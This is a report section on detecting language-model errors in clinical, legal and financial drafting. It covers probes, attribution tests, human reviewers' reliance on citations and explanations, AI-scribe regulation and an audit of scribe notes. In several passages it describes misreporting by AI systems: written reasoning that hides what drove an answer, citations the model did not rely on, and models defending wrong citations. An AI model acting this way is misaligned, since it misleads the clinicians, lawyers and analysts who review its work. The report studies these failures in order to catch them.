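Consistent errors are common in at least one of this report's fields, finance. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Wang compared each answer with eight new samples. When all eight agreed with the answer, it was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Semantic entropy is close to useless for detecting these errors. It also did poorly on questions about popular misconceptions, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers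 that use the model's activations.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) also records the probability that the model assigned to its own words. This could in principle expose an error that the model repeats but gives a low probability. It helped little in Wang's test, where the best single signal from these probabilities scored only 0.55 to 0.62 among the unanimous FinQA answers.

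### Training a probe

Each layer of a model represents every token, or word fragment, as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns that list, $\mathbf h$, into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in $\mathbf h$ by a weight from $\mathbf w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a value $p$ between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 gives $p\approx 0.88$.

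To train the probe, researchers run the language model over statements labelled true or false and record $\mathbf h$ for each. They then adjust $\mathbf w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the false statements and low for the true ones. The language model doesn't change. The probe adds so little computation that it can flag a word while the model is still writing the sentence.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. Labelling the training text by hand would have taken a long time, so they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and mark it as supported or not. The resulting labels contained quite a few mistakes. Someone who relabelled 50 of the entities agreed with 84% of the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text from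 Wikipedia, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

An entity such as "born in 2002" covers several tokens, and perhaps only the last is wrong. The probe therefore scores every token and gives the entity the highest of those scores. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trains small additions to the language model reached 0.90. A form of semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71. The two probes did about as well on medical questions that were not in the training data, scoring 0.87 and 0.91, while semantic entropy scored 0.60.

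These scores are still too low to rely on. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities, the better probe caught 71% of the invented ones in the medical answers. If an answer named 100 entities and five were invented, the probe would flag three or four of the five along with nine or ten correct ones, so nearly three in four flags would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also tried having the model stop and decline to answer when the probe's score got too high. Reducing errors substantially this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

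The labels also concern facts about the world, not agreement with a source. In a mistaken statement such as "the patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day", the drug is real and the dose is normal, but the error is in connecting them to this patient. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't explicitly target wrong relations between real things or contradictions of a supplied document, and those are the errors that matter most in a discharge summary.

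### Probes on new kinds of text

A probe is trained on one collection of text, but a hospital or bank would use it on another. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how much this change reduces performance in medicine. They trained probes on textbook-style answers to medical exam questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and then changed one aspect of the text at a time. On new questions of the same kind, the probes' average AUROC was 0.775.

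In finance, Wang trained probes on FinQA and tested them on TAT-QA, another set of questions about company reports, and vice versa. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) has the only result for law. It tested classifiers that use the activity of individual neurons, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and on six subjects. The legal task was CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice questions about court holdings that Demir used to test pairs of models. The "financial" task was labelling the sentiment of short phrases, which has little to do with checking figures.

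| Difference between training and use | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another medical specialty (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| Another writing style (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.10 |
| Another collection of medical exam questions (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.12 or 0.21 |
| Another collection of financial questions (Wang) | 0.07 to 0.16 |
| Another of the six subjects (Vaddi and Vaddi) | 0.22 |

The last loss leaves an AUROC of 0.563, barely better than guessing. The loss of 0.21 in medicine is more surprising, because both collections consist of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of the new questions in the format of the old ones, and the result hardly changed. They suspect that examiners write wrong answers differently in the two collections, which would mean the probe had partly learned how one set of examiners writes them.

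Clinical shorthand was the hardest writing style for all four models. The probes also tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation, so a phrase such as "no known drug allergies" might cause false alarms. They did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones. However, the probabilities they gave were poor guides to the actual chance of error, differing from the true frequencies by an average of 34 percentage points, and by 13.5 after a standard correction.

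Training on more varied text helps. When Mishra and colleagues mixed all four writing styles in the training data, the probes recovered about 0.06 of the 0.10. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar effect with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes that worked on several kinds of factual statement failed to detect sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

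Wang's probes were most useful where semantic entropy fails. On unanimous FinQA answers, they scored 0.70 to 0.77, about 0.13 to 0.15 above the best single signal from the output probabilities. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had learned nothing. It still scored about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text, so that is the right baseline for a probe, rather than 0.5.

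A probe that used the model's activations from before it started its answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the same unanimous answers, so it must have been detecting questions the model tends to get wrong. That is enough to decide which answers a person should review first. If a bank used the full probe to pick the most suspicious 20% of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers for review, reviewers would see 45% of the errors, compared with 20% if the bank picked answers at random.

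### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, partly explains what probes detect. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between names a model can recall facts about and names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

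They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four types, some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. For example, "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name feature, and "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name feature.

The researchers artificially strengthened these features to test whether they affect the model's behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature appears to work by reducing how much later parts of the model attend to the name, which makes it harder for them to extract facts about it.

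In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) got similar results with the newer Gemma-4-12B. Changing a single direction in its activations raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to 0%.

These experiments show fairly convincingly that the models have an internal signal of familiarity that influences whether they answer. But a model can be familiar with a subject and still get facts about it wrong. It may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example of an error that comes from the same process as a correct answer.

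Researchers sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as dependent on associations with the name if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. About 16% of errors met this test. Probes detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the others. Errors that depended on associations were more common for popular subjects, which people presumably ask about most.

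A familiarity detector might therefore catch an invented court case with an unusual name. It could also flag a real but obscure decision, and it would probably pass *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which is famous but has been overruled. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trains a separate probe for each field of a bibliographic reference, such as the author list. For legal citations, separate probes for the name, number and page might be worth trying. None of this helps much with checking a patient's dose, because the model was trained on text about the drug but not about the patient.

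Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers directly. The best one in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73. A feature like this is useful as one signal among several, but too weak to be the only basis for deciding whether a doctor should see a sentence.

### Whether the model used its source

A cited document may support a statement without having influenced it. The simplest test for influence is to delete the cited passage, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes.

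Suppose a summary gives the warfarin dose as 2.5 mg and cites the note of 12 March. If the model answers "5 mg" without that note, the note probably mattered. If it still answers "2.5 mg", another note may contain the same dose, or the model may have guessed it because 2.5 mg is common. A single run can also change by chance, so it is better to compare probabilities. For an answer $a$ and a set of passages $C$, the effect of passage $j$ is

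$$D_j=\ln P(a\mid C)-\ln P(a\mid C\text{ without }j).$$

In one experiment, *ContextCite* counts a passage as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two, which means $|D_j|$ is at least 0.69.

Removing 50 passages one at a time takes 50 extra runs, and it can miss passages that duplicate each other. If two notes both give the dose as 2.5 mg, deleting either one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. *ContextCite* instead removes random combinations of passages. *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on making such tests faster, describes the procedure. Let $v_j$ be 1 if passage $j$ stays and 0 if it goes. The program records how the probability of the original answer changes for each combination, on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 1, and fits

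$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid v)}{1-P(a\mid v)}\approx b+\sum_j w_jv_j.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the passage's attribution score. Lasso, the fitting method, sets most weights to zero on the assumption that only a few passages matter, so it needs fewer runs.

In a simplified version with the two notes, either note is enough for the model to answer "2.5 mg", and the result scores 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The four combinations (neither note, each note alone, and both) then score 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four are equally likely, the best straight-line fit (without the Lasso penalty) gives each note a weight of 0.5. The fit isn't exact, since it predicts 1.25 when both notes are present, but it credits both notes, while removing one note at a time would credit neither.

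If the model writes "5 mg" and an outdated note from 11 March has a high weight, a developer can tell from the weight that the model relied on that note, but not whether the dose is current.

Citations often fail this kind of test. Wallat and colleagues found in 2024 that for up to 57% of citations, the model hadn't relied on the cited document. The problem seems likely to be worse in law than in medicine, because models learn a lot of case law in training and can write a holding first and attach a matching opinion afterwards, whereas they can't have learned a new patient's dose in training.

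### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take this text for a record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers can test whether the text is accurate in much the same way as they test a citation. For example, they can add a remark to the model's input that the ward doctor thinks the dose is 5 mg. If the answer switches to 5 mg and the written reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning left out something that influenced the answer. They can also delete or corrupt the written steps before the model answers. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps.

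Vaddi and Vaddi summarise the earlier findings. Turpin and colleagues showed that written reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and Lanham and colleagues found that its faithfulness varies by type of task. These results date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't measure how often current models' written reasoning is unfaithful. They do show that a plausible chain of steps needs testing before anyone treats it as an audit trail.

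Ferrando's group made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a well-known basketball player by strengthening the unknown-name feature in its activations. They counted a response as a refusal if the model gave a reason such as a lack of information. In a sense that reason fits the altered signal, but it falsely describes what the model could have answered.

Written reasoning can also contain all the right evidence and still end in a wrong answer. In Wang's test, 38% to 53% of the unanimous wrong answers came from reasoning that included every figure needed for the calculation. The model then used the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake. An analyst could have caught these errors by recalculating the result, but not by only checking the figures against the filing.

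### What a buyer can run

A probe needs the model's activations, which companies selling online access to a model generally don't provide. Wang's probes therefore work only for institutions that run their own models. Semantic entropy needs only text, but the model must generate several extra answers to each question. A buyer can also delete a passage and rerun the model, but can compare exact probabilities only if the seller provides them. Using a smaller open model as a stand-in takes less computation, but *AttriBoT* found that its attributions match the original model's less closely.

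Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid the access problem by probing a different model. This "observer" processes the source passages, the question and the finished answer, and the probe uses the observer's activations, so it doesn't matter who wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues had already found that their probes lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on text written by other models.

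Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the passages that the source doesn't support. Its labels concern factual consistency, unlike those in the other probe studies. The probe scored 0.879 to 0.894 with four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The answers came from six models, and leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02.

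Asking the same observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave scores of only 0.42 to 0.73. That comparison used a single untuned prompt, so better instructions might close some of the gap. The probe also scored lower on GPT-4's answers, at 0.81, than on the whole collection. Part of its overall score comes from distinguishing models that make many errors from those that make few.

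All six models that wrote the answers date from 2023, and the study's claims don't cover medicine, law or finance. On summaries from another collection, the score fell to between 0.64 and 0.70. The observer has to run exactly as it did in training, since an accidental change in numerical precision lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.16. A hospital can control this on its own computers, and a vendor's update to the writing model wouldn't change the observer. The hospital would still need to label a few hundred of its own discharge summaries to measure how many errors the probe misses.

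## How evidence and explanations affect human reviewers

A probe or an LLM judge can flag a sentence, but a person usually decides what to do about it and signs the document. Professional rules in medicine, law and finance rely on that person. The rules clearly specify who must check the document but are mostly vague about how to check it. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss errors.

### Who has to check

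A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports the brief's arguments or there is a serious case for changing the law. This applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much checking is needed depends on the AI tool and the task.

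Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on three lawyers behind a brief that cited authorities AI had invented. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors anyway. An extra lawyer on a brief does not guarantee an extra check. Penalties can also be much heavier, as when the New York solo practitioner who had given up his legal database lost his client's whole case.

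In finance, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must certify that, to their knowledge, its annual report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reminded those firms in 2024 that its existing rules on supervision also apply to generative AI. In their 2011 guidance on models, bank regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people independent of the model's developers. A model can pass this review, which looks at the model as a whole, and still report last year's operating expenses as this year's, so someone also has to check individual figures.

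NHS England's letter to hospital boards of 29 July 2026, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, makes users of AI scribes responsible for reviewing and approving anything the scribe writes before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also tells boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

### AI scribes in the NHS

On the same day, the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, explained which scribes it regulates in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A product that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Neither is one that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record, as long as a clinician reviews and edits the draft. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself. An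 ordinary summariser also becomes a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

All five of the guidance's examples of non-device products include a clinician's review. This review therefore partly replaces a device assessment, which seems reasonable only if clinicians find the errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

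Patients have already found errors that clinicians missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), which the patient watchdog published in July, describes a summary that gave a patient the wrong diagnosis. The patient happened to be a healthcare professional and noticed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, lists more cases from the watchdog:

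- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

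These cases come from just 44 stories that people chose to share with Healthwatch England, so they don't show how common the errors are. The watchdog considers it unclear whether scribes' notes are more or less accurate than clinicians' notes. In a representative poll of 4,039 adults that it commissioned in April 2026, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the healthcare professional clearly committed to checking the text. The watchdog wants national standards that set out staff's duty to check summaries and how they should do so.

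Stanciuc counts 27 AI scribes in use in England, and the rules for them may change. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI, and the MHRA will begin consulting next year on which AI products count as medical devices.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

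Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

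Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates that law to 24 July 2026. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

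Even then, many tools that draft briefs or answer questions about company accounts will probably fall outside these rules, because the Act regulates particular uses rather than whole professions. For example, Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but doesn't mention law firms' drafting software. It covers credit scoring, but not answers about a company's operating expenses. An AI clinical scribe could come under the 2028 date if it counts as a medical device.

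### Missed errors in drafted messages

All these rules assume that reviewers will notice errors in a draft. Biro's group tested this assumption in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

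The sample is small, and physicians may be less careful in a simulation than with real patients, or more careful because they know researchers are watching. Either way, the result gives little support for treating a clinician's approval as proof that a text is correct. It also does not show whether better evidence on the screen would have helped.

### Physicians with a citing assistant

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it based its answer on. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

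Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to incorrect ones. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians and fell for one.

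To find out whether the physicians trusted CORA at the right moments, Chanda and colleagues used two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and gives the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and gives the share in which the physician didn't budge:

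$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{110}{171}\approx 64.3\%,\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{31}{48}\approx 64.6\%.$$

Someone who always copies CORA has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and these values are reversed for someone who always ignores it. Appropriate reliance means both are high.

Accuracy alone is a bad way to judge a reviewer. Reviewers are there to catch errors, and one who copies every answer from an accurate system scores well without catching any. In the same counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer would have beaten the 82.6% that the physicians achieved with its help. They lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and only 17 by accepting bad advice. The other six abandoned answers came when CORA agreed with the physician, so they may be slips.

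Citations made a large difference to both measures:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation did.

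It was reasonable for reviewers to take citations seriously, because a supportive citation is good evidence on average. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found at least one supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when an answer with a supportive citation is wrong, the citation makes the error harder to catch.

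The bottom row has only 23 and 25 decisions, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The gap is still too large to attribute to chance. Its cause is less certain, because the physicians rated the support themselves and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passage more generously, in which case the rating is partly a result of being persuaded. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting, merely related and contradictory passages, which could separate the passage's effect on the physician's decision from the decision's effect on the rating.

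They also go too far in arguing that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. A passage can be out of date, and a physician who accepts an answer based on it has still read the passage correctly.

The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the citations. It also had no group that reconsidered their answers without CORA. Reconsidering alone probably explains little of the gain, though, because in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, the physician never ended up with the right answer.

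### Passages and written explanations

CORA's users had to answer exam questions, whereas someone who signs a discharge summary has to compare a text with its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the second. They had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. The participants came from the general public, and each saw one kind of evidence:

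- The full article as a PDF, which they could search.
- The three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, chosen by a standard search program.
- An explanation by GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model that Irons and colleagues had instructed to justify the answer.

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Acceptance differed a lot. If a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, and a group has accuracy $Q$ and accepts a share $A$ of the answers, the share of wrong answers it catches is

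$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{Q-A}{w}\right).$$

With $w=0.3$, the published averages give the approximate figures in the last column:

| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

People who read an explanation worked fastest and let about three in five errors through. Their overall accuracy was still fairly high because they accepted nearly all the correct answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 95% and the passage group about 84%. This gap would widen as the drafting model became more accurate. A company that tested its review screen by overall accuracy would then choose explanations, even though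 reviewers who read them miss twice as many errors as those who read passages.

The group given explanations missed about 60% of the errors, roughly three times the share missed by the group given passages (about 19%), so "double" understates the difference between them.

By the same calculation, however, people given passages wrongly rejected about 16% of the sound answers, compared with 9% for people given the full article and 2% for people given explanations. Three paragraphs sometimes don't contain enough to confirm an answer, especially a list or a summary that draws on the whole article. On those longer answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance.

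The explanations in this test were unusually one-sided. The model was instructed to defend each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway, and participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A checker that is free to disagree should do less damage, but the models in Verma's test of legal citations defended wrong page numbers without being instructed to.

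In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such harm from explanations. They gave 208 people eight claims each, along with Qwen2.5-14B's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third neither. All participants could click to open two evidence documents before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

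Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. The main difference from the experiment by Irons and colleagues is probably that these participants could see the evidence. The explanation group in the Irons experiment had no access to the article, so it couldn't catch a misleading explanation by checking the source. Warren's participants could, and some described spotting errors in the AI's logic that way. Neither experiment establishes whether access to the source made the difference, because Irons and colleagues never combined an explanation with the source and Warren and colleagues never removed the evidence. Half of the verdicts in Warren's experiment were wrong, which may have made participants more suspicious than they would be of an accurate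 system.

Explanations reduced how much of the evidence participants opened. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less. This is harmless while the explanations are accurate, but clinicians who stop opening the evidence can't use it to catch a bad explanation.

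### What to put on the screen

Showing the source passage itself next to the claim is the best-supported choice. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas nearly all of their own participants opened at least one document inside the task. Their participants were paid volunteers with up to five minutes per claim, so a busy doctor will probably open fewer documents.

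The passage has to settle the claim, not just cover the same subject. For the patient on warfarin, the outdated 11 March note seems to fully support the old dose unless the reader also sees the 12 March note. Showing the date, author and type of each note would help. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources, and participants tried to guess which ones were reliable, sometimes trusting a document more because it contained statistics.

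Showing evidence against a claim as well as for it might have prevented some of the 15 mistaken switches in the CORA experiment, but none of the three experiments tested this. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that presented both sides reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. For a patient's record, a program could search for the newest conflicting dose or any note that contradicts the diagnosis. It would also find old notes that no longer apply, which the reader would have to spend time dismissing.

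Certainty scores affect how much people rely on an AI's verdict. Warren's participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the AI's stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Written explanations of the uncertainty had no clear effect on reliance, and some participants found them confusing. A score helps only if it matches the real chance of error, and the scores from Mishra and colleagues' medical probes did not.

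A screen could highlight the risky details, namely drug names, doses, allergies and negations. These highlights would have covered most of the errors that patients reported to Healthwatch England, but readers might skim the rest of the text. None of these experiments tested this. A fair test would plant errors in both the highlighted and the plain text and count how many people find in each.

Some designers want reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the system's. The CORA experiment required physicians to do this, and also to rate every source before making their final decision. They still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The experiment had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the number would have been higher if they had seen CORA's answer first. But the procedure isn't enough by itself, and it takes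 extra time.

### Checking time and time saved

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* reports NHS England's estimate that scribes could save clinicians up to two or three minutes per consultation. At the 33 seconds per answer that people needed when given passages, a reviewer could check five claims in three minutes, but a summary with 30 claims would take 16.5 minutes. The clinicians who labelled VeriFact's test data had to search the chart themselves and took over four times as long per judgment.

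Reviewing a consultation note should go much faster than this, because a doctor who has just spoken to the patient can confirm many statements from memory in a second or two. Memory helps less with a discharge summary, which covers days of care by many people, because the doctor who signs it may have seen only part of that care.

Reported time savings may partly depend on how little people check. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, 141 used an AI scribe. Of these, 80% said it reduced their documentation time, and 32% said it made errors often or always. Comparing every line of a note with a transcript could take up all the time saved, but the survey's headline figures don't separate GPs who do this from those who glance at the note and sign it.

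Based on the experiment by Irons and colleagues, reviewers take 3.8 minutes longer to check 30 claims with passages than with explanations. If one of the 30 is wrong, passages raise the chance of catching it from about 40% to about 81%, so reviewers spend roughly nine and a half more minutes reading for each additional error they catch. That is little time to spend on catching a wrong warfarin dose but a lot for a misspelled street name. A hospital without time to check every claim this way could require passages for doses, allergies and diagnoses, and accept a quicker look at the rest.

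## Measuring how good a checker is

A hospital can let a program do some of the checking only if it knows how many errors the program misses and how many correct claims it wrongly flags. NHS England tells hospitals that adopt an AI scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. But *One note in three* points out that there is no agreed standard for producing this rate. The choice of standard can change the rate severalfold.

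### An audit of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues published this audit in August 2026, together with their study of omissions. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. They took 102 consultations from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench and wrote the other 40 themselves. None involved a real patient, and the scribes had no patient record to draw on.

Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one upheld error.

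Some of the errors are serious. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. That error could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations.

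Other errors might not happen where the scribe has the patient's details. In one case the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe filled in "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The 618 errors also include repeats, because several searches could find the same error. One way of grouping them leaves about 265 distinct errors, but repeats don't affect the share of notes with an error.

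The audit has no clinicians' notes for comparison, so it can't show whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI notes were consistently rated lower in quality, but the ratings also cover organisation and usefulness.

### Changing one instruction

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, under a lenient instruction. The model had to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

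| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with GPT-5.4 deciding, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same scribes can therefore have errors in about a quarter of their notes or in nearly all of them, depending on the review instruction. In this sample, the lenient review kept all 134 errors that the strict panel upheld and added 889 more, so the two instructions mainly differ in their threshold for counting something as an error. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

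Strictness also changes which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier scribe audits but only 23.1% in this one, where the strict panel upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications and 6.1% of possible omissions. Reviewers can check whether a statement is in the transcript, but they have to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Reviewers told to reject anything debatable will therefore reject most possible omissions.

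Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which errors the panel had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the study agreed that 20 of 21 upheld errors were genuine (95% interval 77.3% to 99.2%), and a clinician not involved in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample (75.8% to 100%). But they also considered all 13 rejected errors in their samples genuine, which Fox and colleagues had drawn from those the panel rated highly important but still rejected. The strict count therefore probably leaves out many real errors.

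Together, the clinicians rejected one of 46 items. Either nearly everything the models flagged was real, or clinicians tend to agree with flags they are shown. Deliberately false flags would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the samples contained none. Composo, the evaluation company whose employees wrote the paper, benefits if buyers think scribes need evaluating. The prompts and findings are public, but the notes and product names are not, so nobody else can reproduce the rate for a particular scribe.

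### Errors per sentence and errors per note

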